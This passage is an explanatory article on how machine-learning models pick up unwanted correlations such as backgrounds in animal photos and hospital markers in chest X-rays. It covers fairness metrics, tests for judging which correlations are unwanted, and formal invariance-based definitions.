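# Deciding Which Learned Correlations Are Unwanted Bias in Training Data

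## How models learn correlations, and what "bias" means

In machine learning, a program works out a rule from recorded examples instead of a programmer writing the rule by hand. Banks use such rules to score loan applications, and ecologists use them to identify animals in photographs. The rule, called a model, relies on correlations. It uses whatever went together with the right answer in the examples to guess the answer in new cases. The model's builder wants some of these correlations and would reject others if they could see them. People usually call the unwanted ones "bias in the training data", but the term is awkward because "bias" has several technical meanings, one of which refers to something every model needs.

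### Fitting a rule to examples

An example in a training set has two parts. Its features are the properties a model can use to predict, such as an applicant's income or the colour of a pixel, whether or not anyone chose them deliberately. Its label is the recorded answer: "repaid", say, or "cow". Training is a search for a function that turns features into labels with as little error as possible. Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020), in *Bias in Machine Learning*, write the search as picking, from some family of candidate functions, the f that minimises

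L(f) = Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

where xᵢ stands for the features of example i and yᵢ for its label. For every example the program takes the difference between prediction and label, squares it and adds it to a total. Then it adjusts the numerical weights inside f to bring the total down, and repeats. No term in the sum concerns why a feature goes with a label.

Minimizing the sum L also doesn't determine a single function. Only one straight line passes through two given points, but infinitely many curves do. Hellström and colleagues point out that, similarly, infinitely many functions match any dataset perfectly. These functions all score zero on L and differ only in their predictions for cases outside the dataset, which are the predictions people need.

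*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard example, an image classifier trained to tell cows from camels. Most of the cow photographs show green pasture, and most of the camel photographs show desert. The classifier does well in training but fails on easy pictures of cows on a sandy beach, because it has learned to label green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel". If every cow in the training photographs stood on grass and every camel on sand, a rule based on the animal's shape and a rule based on the ground would both have zero training error, and L would not favor the shape rule. The ground rule is a shortcut, meaning that it succeeds on the training data by using a correlation the builder did not want.

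The cow-and-camel classifier was a thought experiment. Later papers, including Bell and Wang's *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (2026), credit it to *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), but Beery and colleagues never trained such a classifier. They ran photographs of cows through a commercial image tagger, which returned "cow" with 0.99 confidence for an alpine pasture. For two beach scenes, "cow" was not among its top five labels. They also trained a classifier on pictures from ten camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by an animal's heat or movement. It misidentified 19% of animals in new pictures from those ten sites and 41% at nine new sites in the same region, where the mix of species was similar.

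*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) measured the conflict between animal and background with a dataset called Waterbirds, made by pasting birds from one photograph collection onto land or water scenes from another. The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land, so a rule that uses only the background is right 95% of the time. A standard image network classified every training image correctly and averaged 97.3% accuracy in testing, but its accuracy was 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations.

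In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) deleted the 240 exceptions. Under ordinary training, overall accuracy fell from 93.6% to 68.4%, and accuracy on the worst combination fell from 74.9% to 33.4%. (The overall figures are not comparable with the 2019 one, which weights each combination by its share of the training set.) When a correlation is perfect, the data can't determine which rule the network learns. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) got above 90% on the worst combination with no exceptions, but they supplied the missing information from outside by first training the network on cut-out objects pasted onto random backgrounds.

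Large general-purpose models still have this problem. Roder and Schweighofer also tested Qwen3-VL-Thinking, a current model that takes both pictures and text, without training it on Waterbirds but with an instruction to ignore the background. It scored 86.5% overall and 70.6% on the worst combination. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) catalogued 124 types of spurious correlation in models of this sort, and the best of the 15 models it tested in mid-2025 answered 37.1% of its questions correctly. It based those questions on ones that OpenAI's GPT-4o had already got wrong, so the score is evidence that such errors exist across many models but doesn't measure how common they are in ordinary use.

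### Three things "bias" can mean

Many rules can fit the training data equally well. A learning algorithm's inductive bias is the set of assumptions that lead it to prefer one of these rules over another. The idea goes back to a 1980 paper by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, which argues that an algorithm can't classify new examples without such a bias. For every rule that fits the training examples and labels a new photograph "cow", there is another that labels it "camel" but gives the same output for every other photograph. Both rules fit the training examples, so the algorithm needs some other reason to prefer one before it can label the new photograph.

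Builders supply inductive bias in different ways. *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (2018) gives the example of a spam filter restricted to weighted sums of word frequencies. Another common choice is a preference for simple rules, and many neural networks have something like it even when nobody designed it in. Whether this preference helps depends on the case. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how it leads networks to favour backgrounds over objects, since a patch of green is easier to detect than the outline of a cow. So the assumption that makes learning possible can also lead a model to rely on a shortcut. *AI biases as asymmetries* (2025), a review of the different senses of "bias", points out that at least one of the rules that fit the training data gets every new case wrong. Some inductive bias is necessary, but that does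 not make any particular one good.

Statisticians mean something else. For them bias is a property of an estimate, the difference between its expected value and the true value:

bias = E[estimate] − true value

A bathroom scale that reads one kilogram heavy has a statistical bias of one kilogram, and averaging a thousand readings will not remove it. A biased estimate can still have a lower expected error than an unbiased one, because expected squared error equals bias squared plus variance, which measures how much the estimate changes from sample to sample. An unbiased estimate with a variance of 9 has an expected squared error of 9. One with a bias of 1 and a variance of 4 has an expected squared error of 5, and most people would prefer it. Inductive and statistical bias also interact. *How to Shift Bias* presents a simple model in which a strong, correct inductive bias minimizes statistical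 bias, while a strong, incorrect one maximizes it.

The third sense of "bias", the one used in newspaper headlines, is unfair treatment of people, typically because of their race or sex. Of the three senses, only this one is a criticism by definition.

Removing all bias is therefore not a coherent aim. Removing inductive bias would leave a model that can reproduce its training set but can't predict anything beyond it, and removing statistical bias would sometimes make predictions worse. Requiring a model to treat everyone and everything alike would not help either. *AI biases as asymmetries*, following the philosopher Thomas Kelly, defines bias in general as the breaking of some relevant symmetry, and notes that a hospital breaks a symmetry on purpose when it directs care to patients at higher risk. A workable aim has to specify which asymmetry is unwanted and which standard it violates.

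### Correlation, cause and change

Two quantities correlate when a change in one tends to come with a change in the other. In an example from Bell and Wang, fewer people in Montréal drink their morning coffee outdoors on colder days. Causation is a stronger claim, and a popular test for it is intervention. By this test, one thing causes another if changing the first changes the second. For example, watering a field in a drought raises the harvest.

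Two things can also be correlated because a third causes both. *Spurious correlation, machine learning, and causality* (Luis Moneda, 2021) uses the classic example of ice cream sales and crime. Hot weather increases both, because people buy more ice cream and spend more time in public places. Banning ice cream would therefore not reduce crime.

In statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal association that arises from chance, a common cause or the way someone selected the cases. It can still be useful for prediction. Bell and Wang give the example of the tides and the brightness of the night, which both depend on the phase of the moon. Neither affects the other, but a model could predict tides fairly well from moonlight. Moneda makes the same point about prediction generally, noting that model builders seldom have direct causes to work with and that any signal helps. Machine-learning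 researchers often use "spurious" for correlations they object to on other grounds. "Unwanted correlation" is the safer general term for a learned association that ought to be excluded, whatever the reason.

Unwanted correlations are usually exposed by distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. In Moneda's example, a program that sorts Brazilian football news by club will learn to associate a player's name with a club, which works until the player transfers. *WildIng* (Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo, 2026) reports that an animal classifier was 84.77% accurate on African camera-trap pictures but only 16.17% accurate on American ones. Backgrounds and lighting differ between the continents, but so do the species, so shortcuts cannot explain the whole drop.

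### Three measures from one table

Average accuracy hides most of this, so researchers break results down by group. For decisions about people, they often define the groups by a protected attribute, a personal characteristic that law or ethics restricts as a basis for treating people differently. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) lists race, color, religion, gender, disability and family status.

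Suppose a bank's model decides on 200 loan applications, half from group A and half from group B, and the bank knows who would have repaid. (Real lenders do not learn this about the people they turn down.) The numbers are invented.

| Group | True outcome | Applicants | Approved | Declined | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | would repay | 60 | 54 | 6 | 54/60 = 90% |
| A | would default | 40 | 6 | 34 | 34/40 = 85% |
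| B | would repay | 40 | 28 | 12 | 28/40 = 70% |
| B | would default | 60 | 6 | 54 | 54/60 = 90% |

Overall accuracy is 170 correct decisions out of 200, or 85%. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group of examples where the model does worst. Researchers normally form these groups by combining the label with an attribute, as *SAGE* (2026) does for Waterbirds, where the attribute is the background. Each row of the table here is one such group. The model does worst on the people in group B who would repay, so worst-group accuracy is 70%.

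The demographic parity gap is the difference between groups in the rate of favourable predictions, whatever the true outcome:

P(approved | A) − P(approved | B) = 60/100 − 34/100 = 26 percentage points

*Harnessing value from data science in business* (2021) also gives the same comparison as a ratio, 34/60 or 0.57, with group B in the numerator.

The equal opportunity gap looks only at people whose true outcome is the favourable one, and compares how often the model recognises them:

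P(approved | A, would repay) − P(approved | B, would repay) = 54/60 − 28/40 = 20 percentage points

A model can do well on some of these measures and badly on another. A flawless model would approve exactly the 60 people in A and the 40 in B who would repay. Its worst-group accuracy would be 100% and its equal opportunity gap zero, but its demographic parity gap would be 20 points. Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity for this reason and for a second, which the table can also illustrate. The bank could close its 26-point gap by approving 26 more people from group B, all of whom would default. Approval rates would then match at 60%. The equal opportunity gap would stay at 20 points, because no additional creditworthy applicants in B would get loans, and worst-group accuracy would fall to 28/60, about 47%.

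Neither objection settles which measure to use, because both depend on the true outcome being a fair standard. Someone who thinks past discrimination affected who can repay has a reason to care about the approval rates themselves.

### What the data leave open

All three measures require someone to name the groups first. To compute worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, for example, someone must already have decided that the background is a concern. In the raw pixels, feathers and water are both patterns that correlate with the label "waterbird", and an ecologist mapping where waterbirds live might want a model to use the water. Bell and Wang say the choice depends on the developer's intent and expectations. The training data do not record either, so people building or checking a model cannot tell from the dataset alone which correlations are wanted.

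Unwanted correlations have three main sources. Some are sampling artefacts, which come from how cases got into the dataset and are absent or different in the population of interest, such as the pastures behind cows in photos. Others come from wrong assumptions about what labels and measurements mean, as when a bank treats "approved" in its old files as "creditworthy" and trains a model on its former loan officers' prejudices. Others involve protected attributes, directly or through a proxy such as an area code. These may be accurate but still unwanted, because the law or ordinary decency forbids basing a decision on them.

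## Four tests for calling a learned correlation unwanted

Anyone who calls a learned correlation unwanted needs a reason from outside the data. Bell and Wang, of Meta and McGill University, studied the reasons researchers give. They searched an index of academic papers for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", and drew a random 200 of the 713 results. They discarded papers that were off the subject or of poor quality, which left 49, and added 16 frequently cited works. Both separately read all 65 and noted why the correlations in each paper were considered a problem. They then agreed on a set of categories and, with an assistant, applied them by hand to the rest of the search results. The final count covers 287 papers.

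| Objection to the correlation | Papers | Share of the 287 |
|---|---|---|
| It does not generalise to new data | 126 | 44% |
| It is not relevant to the task | 104 | 36% |
| It is harmful | 80 | 28% |
| A human would not use it | 53 | 18% |
| It is not causal | 12 | 4% |

Some papers gave several reasons, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Only 12 papers relied on causation, which is the sole criterion in the statistical definition of "spurious". The later papers all fitted the four main categories, but the same people wrote the categories and sorted the papers into them. The counts show how popular each reason is among researchers, not whether it is a good one.

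### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

All four reasons seem to apply to one case that Bell and Wang discuss, which makes it useful for comparing them. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. They had 112,120 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a patient-care network in Indiana.

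They scored the networks by AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images reached 0.931 on new images from those two systems and 0.815 on the Indiana images.

Much of the higher score came from identifying the hospital. At Mount Sinai 34.2% of images had the label "pneumonia", against 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana, so in the pooled data about 91% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of those without it came from NIH. A rule that uses only the hospital, ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, has an AUC equal to the average of those two shares, roughly 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried such a rule on their test images and got 0.861. The rule can't help within a single hospital system, where the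 network's AUC was only 0.805 (Mount Sinai) and 0.733 (NIH).

The team trained a second network to identify the hospital from the image alone, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai ones. Heatmaps of the regions that most influenced this network highlighted a metal token, which technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. The token's part in the pneumonia predictions is an inference, because the heatmaps came from the hospital-identifying network, but later accounts, including those of Bell and Wang and of Ye and colleagues, attribute the use of the token to the pneumonia network. Blanking out the token would not have helped much. When the team divided the NIH images into 49 squares, on average 36 of the squares were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

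The best evidence that the pneumonia network used an image's hospital of origin to make predictions comes from an experiment by Zech and colleagues. They assembled five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and varied only how the cases were split between the two hospital systems. When both had the same pneumonia rate, AUC was 0.739 on new images from those two systems and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, AUC rose to 0.899 on new images from the two systems but fell to 0.641 on those from Indiana.

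The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 images there had the pneumonia label. In the original comparison, the network trained on both systems also scored higher in Indiana than networks trained on NIH alone (0.725) or Mount Sinai alone (0.756). The study therefore supports the claim that the shortcut inflated the score inside the training hospitals more strongly than the claim that pooling the data made the network worse elsewhere.

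### Relevance to the task

A marker lying beside the patient has nothing to do with the patient's lungs, so the hospital cue appears to fail the relevance test at once. But the builder has to define the task first, and the verdict can change with the definition. If the task is to find signs of pneumonia in the image, the hospital is irrelevant. If it is to estimate the probability that this patient has pneumonia, the local rate is very relevant, and doctors do interpret X-rays in the light of a patient's history and symptoms. (The gap in rates was not all real. Mount Sinai's labels also counted pneumonia that a radiologist had mentioned only as a possibility.)

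Bell and Wang show the same dependence with a picture from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that gives each image one label out of 1,000. The picture shows a man holding up a fish, and its label is "tench", the species. ImageNet has labels for "scuba diver" and "sturgeon" but none for "angler" or "person". Under these labels, the relevant pixels are those of the fish, so a model that recognises a tench by the hands around it has learned an unwanted correlation. If ImageNet had a label for "angler", the hands in the same picture would be relevant.

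Unwanted correlations are hard to identify in medicine because one disease can be evidence of another. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) built a tool that edits a real chest X-ray to add a chosen disease, and ran the edited images through current diagnostic models. In every model, adding one disease changed the predictions for the others. Adding fluid in the lungs, for example, changed the predicted probability of a hernia. They regard this as a shortcut and retrained a model to remove it, but they accept some of the links that remained, because pneumonia is common in people with lung cancer and fluid in the lungs often comes from a failing heart. Their evidence is weaker because the tool often added an enlarged heart that nobody had asked for, so a model that reported one was sometimes right. An unrequested enlarged heart appeared in 92% of the images edited to show fluid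 in the lungs and in 35–50% of those edited to show each of the other diseases.

The sorting in that study relied on medical knowledge. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) turns this into a procedure in which clinicians review the variables and flag any that could not plausibly cause the outcome but may accompany it because of how a hospital works. This will catch metal tokens, but it would also flag some legitimate evidence, such as symptoms, which do not cause the disease they indicate.

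### Generalisation to new data

The usual check on a model is to test it on examples held back from training. The pneumonia network passed this check with a score of 0.931 because the held-back images came from the same two hospital systems and contained the same cue, but it did worse in Indiana. Whether the cue generalises therefore depends on where someone intends to use the network. In a system that serves only NIH and Mount Sinai, the cue would keep working if disease rates stayed stable.

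The builder must name a target population, but Bell and Wang found that researchers rarely do. Researchers instead refer to "real-world scenarios" or "natural distribution shifts", which could mean photographs from another city or from another continent. A classifier cannot generalise to every possible population, because for any correlation one can describe a population in which it fails. Even the shape of a cow would mislead a classifier in a world full of cow statues. Mathematical versions of this test fix a set of environments in advance, but someone still has to choose the set.

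Restricting a model to one hospital does not remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues found that a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. Pneumonia rates were 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. A network could use these image differences to identify the department and help predict pneumonia, until the hospital replaced a scanner.

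The builder also has to choose a measure, because a model can generalise by one and fail by another. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria trained two networks on NIH images and tested them at Stanford and in Hanoi. The ranking of patients mostly held up. For one network, average AUC, which measures only ranking, fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford on the findings shared with NIH, and rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi, where the labels were probably cleaner. In use, though, a network needs a cut-off score for raising an alarm, and the cut-offs tuned at NIH did not transfer. At Stanford, the proportion of cases of fluid in the lungs caught by the same network fell from 42.4% to 0.8%.

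### Likeness to human judgement

No radiologist would diagnose pneumonia from a metal token, which may be why the case is so memorable. To use human-likeness as a test, the builder must specify which humans the model should match and in which part of their judgement. Bell and Wang point out that psychologists have mostly studied people in rich Western societies, and that some findings about visual perception change when researchers repeat the work elsewhere. Many builders also want a system that does better than people, and human methods alone may not be enough for that.

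The more serious problem is that data contain useful signals that people cannot see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, started from a known weakness of image classifiers: changes to the pixels too small for a person to notice can make a network call a dog a cat. They proposed that the changes work by altering features that really do predict the label. For a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, they call a feature f useful if it correlates with the label on average:

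E[y · f(x)] > 0

A useful feature is also robust if the correlation survives when an adversary makes the worst small change δ to every image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

Ilyas and colleagues then tested whether ordinary photographs contain features that are useful but not robust. They took a photo of, say, a dog, changed it imperceptibly until a trained network classified it as a cat, and relabelled it "cat". They did this to every photo in a collection of small photos in ten classes, choosing the new class at random each time. To a person, the new training set looks like normal pictures with wrong labels. A fresh network trained on it still classified 63.3% of unaltered test photos correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

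A second version of the experiment tested whether faint visible traces of the new class in the altered photos could explain the result. Every class had one fixed wrong label, such as "cat" for all dogs, so anything visibly dog-like would teach the network the wrong answer. Accuracy on normal photos was still 43.7%. The network must have learned from patterns that people do not perceive and that also predict the label in normal photos. A strict human-likeness test would classify these patterns as unwanted.

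Whether that is a loss depends on the conditions of use. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the experiment on five sets of medical images and then trained networks to rely mainly on robust features, which people can generally recognise. On a set of tissue images, this training lowered accuracy from 88.55% to 76.08%, but when the test images were blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded, it raised accuracy from 24.89% to 45.78%. Four of the five sets showed this reversal. The images were only 32 pixels on a side and the damage was artificial, so the size of the trade-off in a real clinic is unknown. *Natural Jammers* (2026) adds that nonrobust features can also cause errors on ordinary, unaltered photographs.

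A human-looking explanation also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly their networks' heatmaps concentrated on the chest and tested whether this distinguished correct alarms from false ones. At NIH it did no better than chance for one network and barely better for the other, while the networks' confidence did moderately well. An inhuman-looking cue is a good reason to investigate, but a weak reason to exclude the cue unless the investigation finds another problem, such as that the cue will be absent at the next hospital.

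### Harm

The harm test requires the builder to say who might be harmed and how. In the X-ray case, one candidate is the healthy patient who gets a false alarm. Zech and colleagues set the cut-off on each test set so that the network would catch 95% of pneumonia cases. On the pooled images from NIH and Mount Sinai, it then raised a false alarm for 29% of the images without pneumonia. The rate was 77% on the Indiana images and also on the NIH images alone. A hospital that bought the system because of the pooled result could therefore get far more false alarms than it expected. With one fixed cut-off, the network could instead miss sick patients at a hospital where pneumonia is usually rare, because it gives them low scores.

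A correlation with a protected attribute is not always harmful in this sense. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, 95% of the people with blond hair are women, and models trained on it to recognise hair colour tend to use gender as well. Researchers routinely call this correlation spurious. Bell and Wang doubt that it does much harm, though a model that uses it may be less accurate for blond men.

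Accuracy does not settle the matter either. Most nurses are women and most chief executives of large US companies are men, so an image generator that depicts them that way reproduces a fact about the world. People may still object that it reinforces a stereotype. Anyone applying the harm test here must decide whether the pictures should show occupations as they are or as they might be, and no measurement of the training data will answer that. (Where a model makes decisions about people, discrimination law may take part of the choice out of the builder's hands.)

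### When the tests disagree

The pneumonia network is an easy example because the tests mostly give the same result. In other cases they conflict, and the person deciding has to know which objection to the correlation matters.

The correlation between moonlight and the tides is spurious in the statistical sense, but it is stable, and using it to predict tides harms nobody. A builder who excluded every non-causal correlation would lose a useful predictor for no benefit. The generalisation test is more sensible here because it would allow the correlation, as long as the target population does not include cloudy nights.

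Chest drains are a harder case. Doctors insert these tubes to treat a collapsed lung, so X-rays that show a collapsed lung often show a drain too. Many hospitals use this treatment, and Zech and colleagues note that a model relying on such a cue might generalise well but have little clinical use. In an emergency department, the patients who need the diagnosis have no drain yet, so the model may miss them. Testing at more hospitals will not expose the fault if the test images also come from patients already being treated.

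Chest drains can have a large effect on how well a model detects collapsed lung. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier model whose AUC for collapsed lung was 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. They tested a newer model, MedCLIP, and found a much smaller gap, 0.840 against 0.812. That gap is hard to interpret because they also inspected five images labeled as having no drain and found drains in three.

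The opposite conflict arises in software that detects abusive comments. Much online abuse is aimed at minorities, so mentions of minority groups have a real and stable correlation with abuse. A model that relies on this correlation will also penalise people who mention their own identity in passing. Bell and Wang cite research in which such systems often rated neutral words like "gay" and "lesbian" as highly toxic. The correlation passes the generalisation test but fails the harm test. Removing it may also harm the same people if the software then lets through more of the abuse directed at them, so the builder has to name the affected group and compare the two kinds of error.

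Some definitions combine two tests, which obscures these conflicts. Ye and colleagues describe spurious correlations as involving "non-essential" features, which is a relevance test, and say they are called spurious because they tend to change when the data shift, which is a generalisation test. A chest drain is non-essential to the diagnosis, but its correlation with the diagnosis may not change when the data shift, so the two tests can conflict.

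*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) presents a method that finds candidate correlations in the changes that further training makes to a model's weights, without anyone labelling them beforehand. In practice, a person who knows the subject still has to inspect the candidates and judge which are worth removing.

The order of the questions matters for that person. The intended use comes first because relevance, generalisation and harm all depend on it, and likeness to human judgement comes last because it is mostly a reason to examine the correlation more closely.

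1. What decision will the prediction inform, and what will people already know when they make it?
2. Where and on whom will the model run, for how long, and which measure of success matters there?
3. Why does this feature go with the label, and will that reason still hold in those places?
4. Who bears the model's mistakes, and could the correlation wrong someone even when the prediction is accurate?
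5. If the only objection is that a person would not use the feature, how much accuracy would the model lose without it, both in familiar conditions and in changed ones?

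## Defining an unwanted correlation formally, and where the definitions fail

In the tests so far, a person who knows the subject has judged whether a correlation is unwanted. Researchers have tried to express parts of that judgement as equations that a program can check or enforce.

### When excluding a cue pays

Suppose a classifier uses two cues to sort photos, half of cows and half of camels. The animal's outline matches the correct label in 90% of the photos, and the background matches it in 95%. Given the label, the two cues' errors are independent.

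| Outline | Background | Share of photos |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% |
| wrong | right | 0.10 × 0.95 = 9.5% |
| right | wrong | 0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5% |
| wrong | wrong | 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5% |

The cues disagree in 14% of photos, and the background is right in about two thirds of those (9.5 of the 14 percentage points). The most accurate rule therefore follows the background when the cues disagree. When they agree, both give the same answer, so this rule always matches the background and is 95% accurate. The outline affects only how confident the classifier should be.

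If the classifier is moved to a place where the background agrees with the label in a share q of photos, the combined rule scores q, while a rule that uses only the outline still scores 90%. Excluding the background improves accuracy only if q is below 90%. At q = 92%, the correlation has weakened, but excluding the background would still lower accuracy by two points. If half the photos come from the original setting and half from one where q is 80%, the combined rule averages 87.5%, so excluding the background raises accuracy by 2.5 points.

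Someone who cares about worst-group accuracy would instead choose the outline-only rule, which gets 90% in every group. The combined rule is always wrong on photos with a misleading background, so its worst-group accuracy is zero, even at q = 95%.

The training data don't contain q, and a test on held-back photos from the same source will favour the background by 95% to 90%. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, prove a related conflict for linear regression with a penalty on large weights. The penalty that gives the lowest error on familiar data lies in a range where a stronger penalty makes the model learn more of the spurious correlation. Tuning a model for the usual test score therefore doesn't minimise its reliance on the spurious feature.

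Arjovsky and colleagues built an experiment with the same structure. They coloured images of handwritten digits red or green and trained a network to separate 0–4 from 5–9. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so the digit's shape matched the label only 75% of the time. Colour matched the label for 80% of images in one training set, 90% in another and 10% in the test set. The network scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test. A network given the images in grey scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% in the test.

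### Invariance across environments

Those two training sets contain a clue. The link between colour and label differs from one to the other, and the link between shape and label does not. Arjovsky and colleagues turned this difference into a definition. Let Φ be a representation, meaning any function of the input, such as one that keeps only the outline. Keep Φ only if

P(Y | Φ(X) = h) is the same in every environment,

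for every value h that occurs in all of them. (Their formal version requires a single classifier on top of Φ to be the best possible one in every environment at once. For the usual measures of error this means that the average label given Φ must match, which for a two-class label is the same condition.)

To apply this to the cow example, we can add a second collection of photos in which the background agrees with the label only 85% of the time. A photo with a cow-like outline shows a cow with probability 90% in both collections, so the outline passes. A photo with a green background shows a cow with probability 95% in the first collection and 85% in the second, so the background fails. The two cues together also fail, because when both indicate a cow, the probability is 99.4% in the first collection and 98.1% in the second.

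A numerical example from the same work connects the definition to causation. A quantity X₁ causes the label Y, and Y causes X₂:

X₁ = noise with variance σ²
Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²
X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

The environments differ in σ². The best linear prediction of Y from both features has weight 1/(σ² + 1) on X₁ and σ²/(σ² + 1) on X₂. With σ² = 10 the weights are 0.09 and 0.91, and with σ² = 20 they are 0.05 and 0.95. A model trained in the ordinary way therefore relies almost entirely on X₂, an effect of the label, and would fail badly if someone changed X₂ directly. The best prediction from X₁ alone has a weight of 1 in both environments. A predictor that uses no features would also be invariant here, so the definition is useful only when combined with a requirement that predictions be accurate.

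Arjovsky and colleagues allow an environment to change anything except the average of the label Y given its direct causes, as long as the noise in Y stays bounded and no causal loops appear. A predictor is invariant across all such environments exactly when it uses only Y's direct causes.

That is a problem for the cows, because an outline is arguably an effect of the animal. Suppose the outline remains 90% reliable for each animal, but one collection contains only 10% cows. A cow-like outline then indicates a cow with probability

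(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%,

compared with 90% in the balanced collection. The outline now fails the definition, although it is as reliable as before. The gap in pneumonia rates between the hospital systems in the chest X-ray study could disqualify genuine signs of disease in the same way.

### How much a set of environments can reveal

The method can also fail because of how the environments are chosen. Two random halves of one dataset follow the same distribution, so every feature passes. Splitting the data on an arbitrary variable produces differences, but Arjovsky and colleagues warn that it can create new spurious correlations and destroy the invariance of interest. They also object to shuffling data before use. The digit images in their experiment came from different writers under different conditions, and shuffling discarded information about which patterns were stable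 across writers.

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes these limits more precise. It defines γ as a measure of how much the average values of the spurious features, given the invariant ones, differ between environments. If γ is zero, even unlimited data may not identify the invariant features. In one setting, the amount of data needed grows as 1/γ², so halving γ quadruples it. A few dissimilar environments can therefore be more useful than many similar ones. For example, if the background agreed with the label 95% of the time in each of a hundred collections of cow photos, comparing the collections would not reveal whether the background was spurious.

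Several sets of features can pass an invariance test, even when the environments are diverse. In *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, Patel (2026) proves that, under suitable conditions, a set passes exactly when it contains every direct cause of the label and none of its effects, so the direct causes are the smallest set that passes. For example, if rain and soil directly determine a harvest, and altitude affects it only through rain, then the set of rain and soil passes, and so does the set of rain, soil and altitude.

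This result requires two conditions on the environments, and either can fail without the other. For each effect of the label, some environment must change how the label influences it, or the selected features may include that effect. Each direct cause must also vary in a way that makes its omission detectable. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) gives similar conditions and adds that a spurious feature must not exactly compensate for a missing genuine one.

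Testing for invariance on a finite sample is harder still. Patel tried two natural designs for a test that should wrongly reject an invariant set only 5% of the time. One wrongly rejected it 49.3% of the time, and the other always did. A third design came closer to 5% but still rejected invariant sets too often.

Invariant predictors can also be computationally hard to find. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) proves that deciding whether any non-trivial linear invariant predictor exists is NP-hard, even with two environments. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can decide this in polynomial time in every case. Zhou and colleagues construct cases in which an exhaustive search would find the invariant feature from a moderate amount of data, but any fast method would also solve a problem they assume to be hard. These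 are worst-case results, so they don't show that a typical dataset is this difficult, but they do mean that failing to find an invariant predictor is weak evidence that none exists.

### Counterfactual invariance

A second definition needs only one environment, but someone has to name the attribute to exclude. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from a common way of testing language software: change "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" in a review and see whether the predicted sentiment changes. Call the excluded attribute Z, and let X(z) be the input as it would have been if Z had had the value z and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor f has counterfactual invariance if its output stays the same whichever value Z takes:

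f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

A predictor that always answers "positive" also satisfies invariance, so *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) pairs invariance tests with sensitivity tests, which make the smallest change to an input that should flip its true label and check that the prediction flips too.

Counterfactual invariance is hard to check directly because nobody observes both versions of an input. If a reviewer saw a comedy, we have their review of it, but not the review they would have written of an otherwise identical horror film. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive conditions that can be checked with ordinary data. They call the part of the input that Z does not affect X*. A counterfactually invariant predictor can use only X*, so if X* is independent of Z, the prediction must be too. Whether X* is independent of Z depends on the direction of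 causation.

**The input causes the label.** Readers vote on whether a product review is helpful after reading it, so the text X causes the votes Y. The attribute to exclude, Z, is the review's sentiment. Sentiment and votes may share a common cause: perhaps people write more cheerfully about books, and book buyers also click "helpful" more often. Two routes connect X* to sentiment:

X* → votes ← type of product → sentiment
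X* → votes ← other parts of the text ← sentiment

On both routes the arrows collide at the votes. Two causes of one effect need not be correlated, just as rain and a garden sprinkler can be independent although both wet the lawn. So X* is independent of Z, and an invariant predictor must satisfy

P(f(X) | Z = 0) = P(f(X) | Z = 1).

If the prediction is a decision such as "approve", this says that the demographic parity gap is zero.

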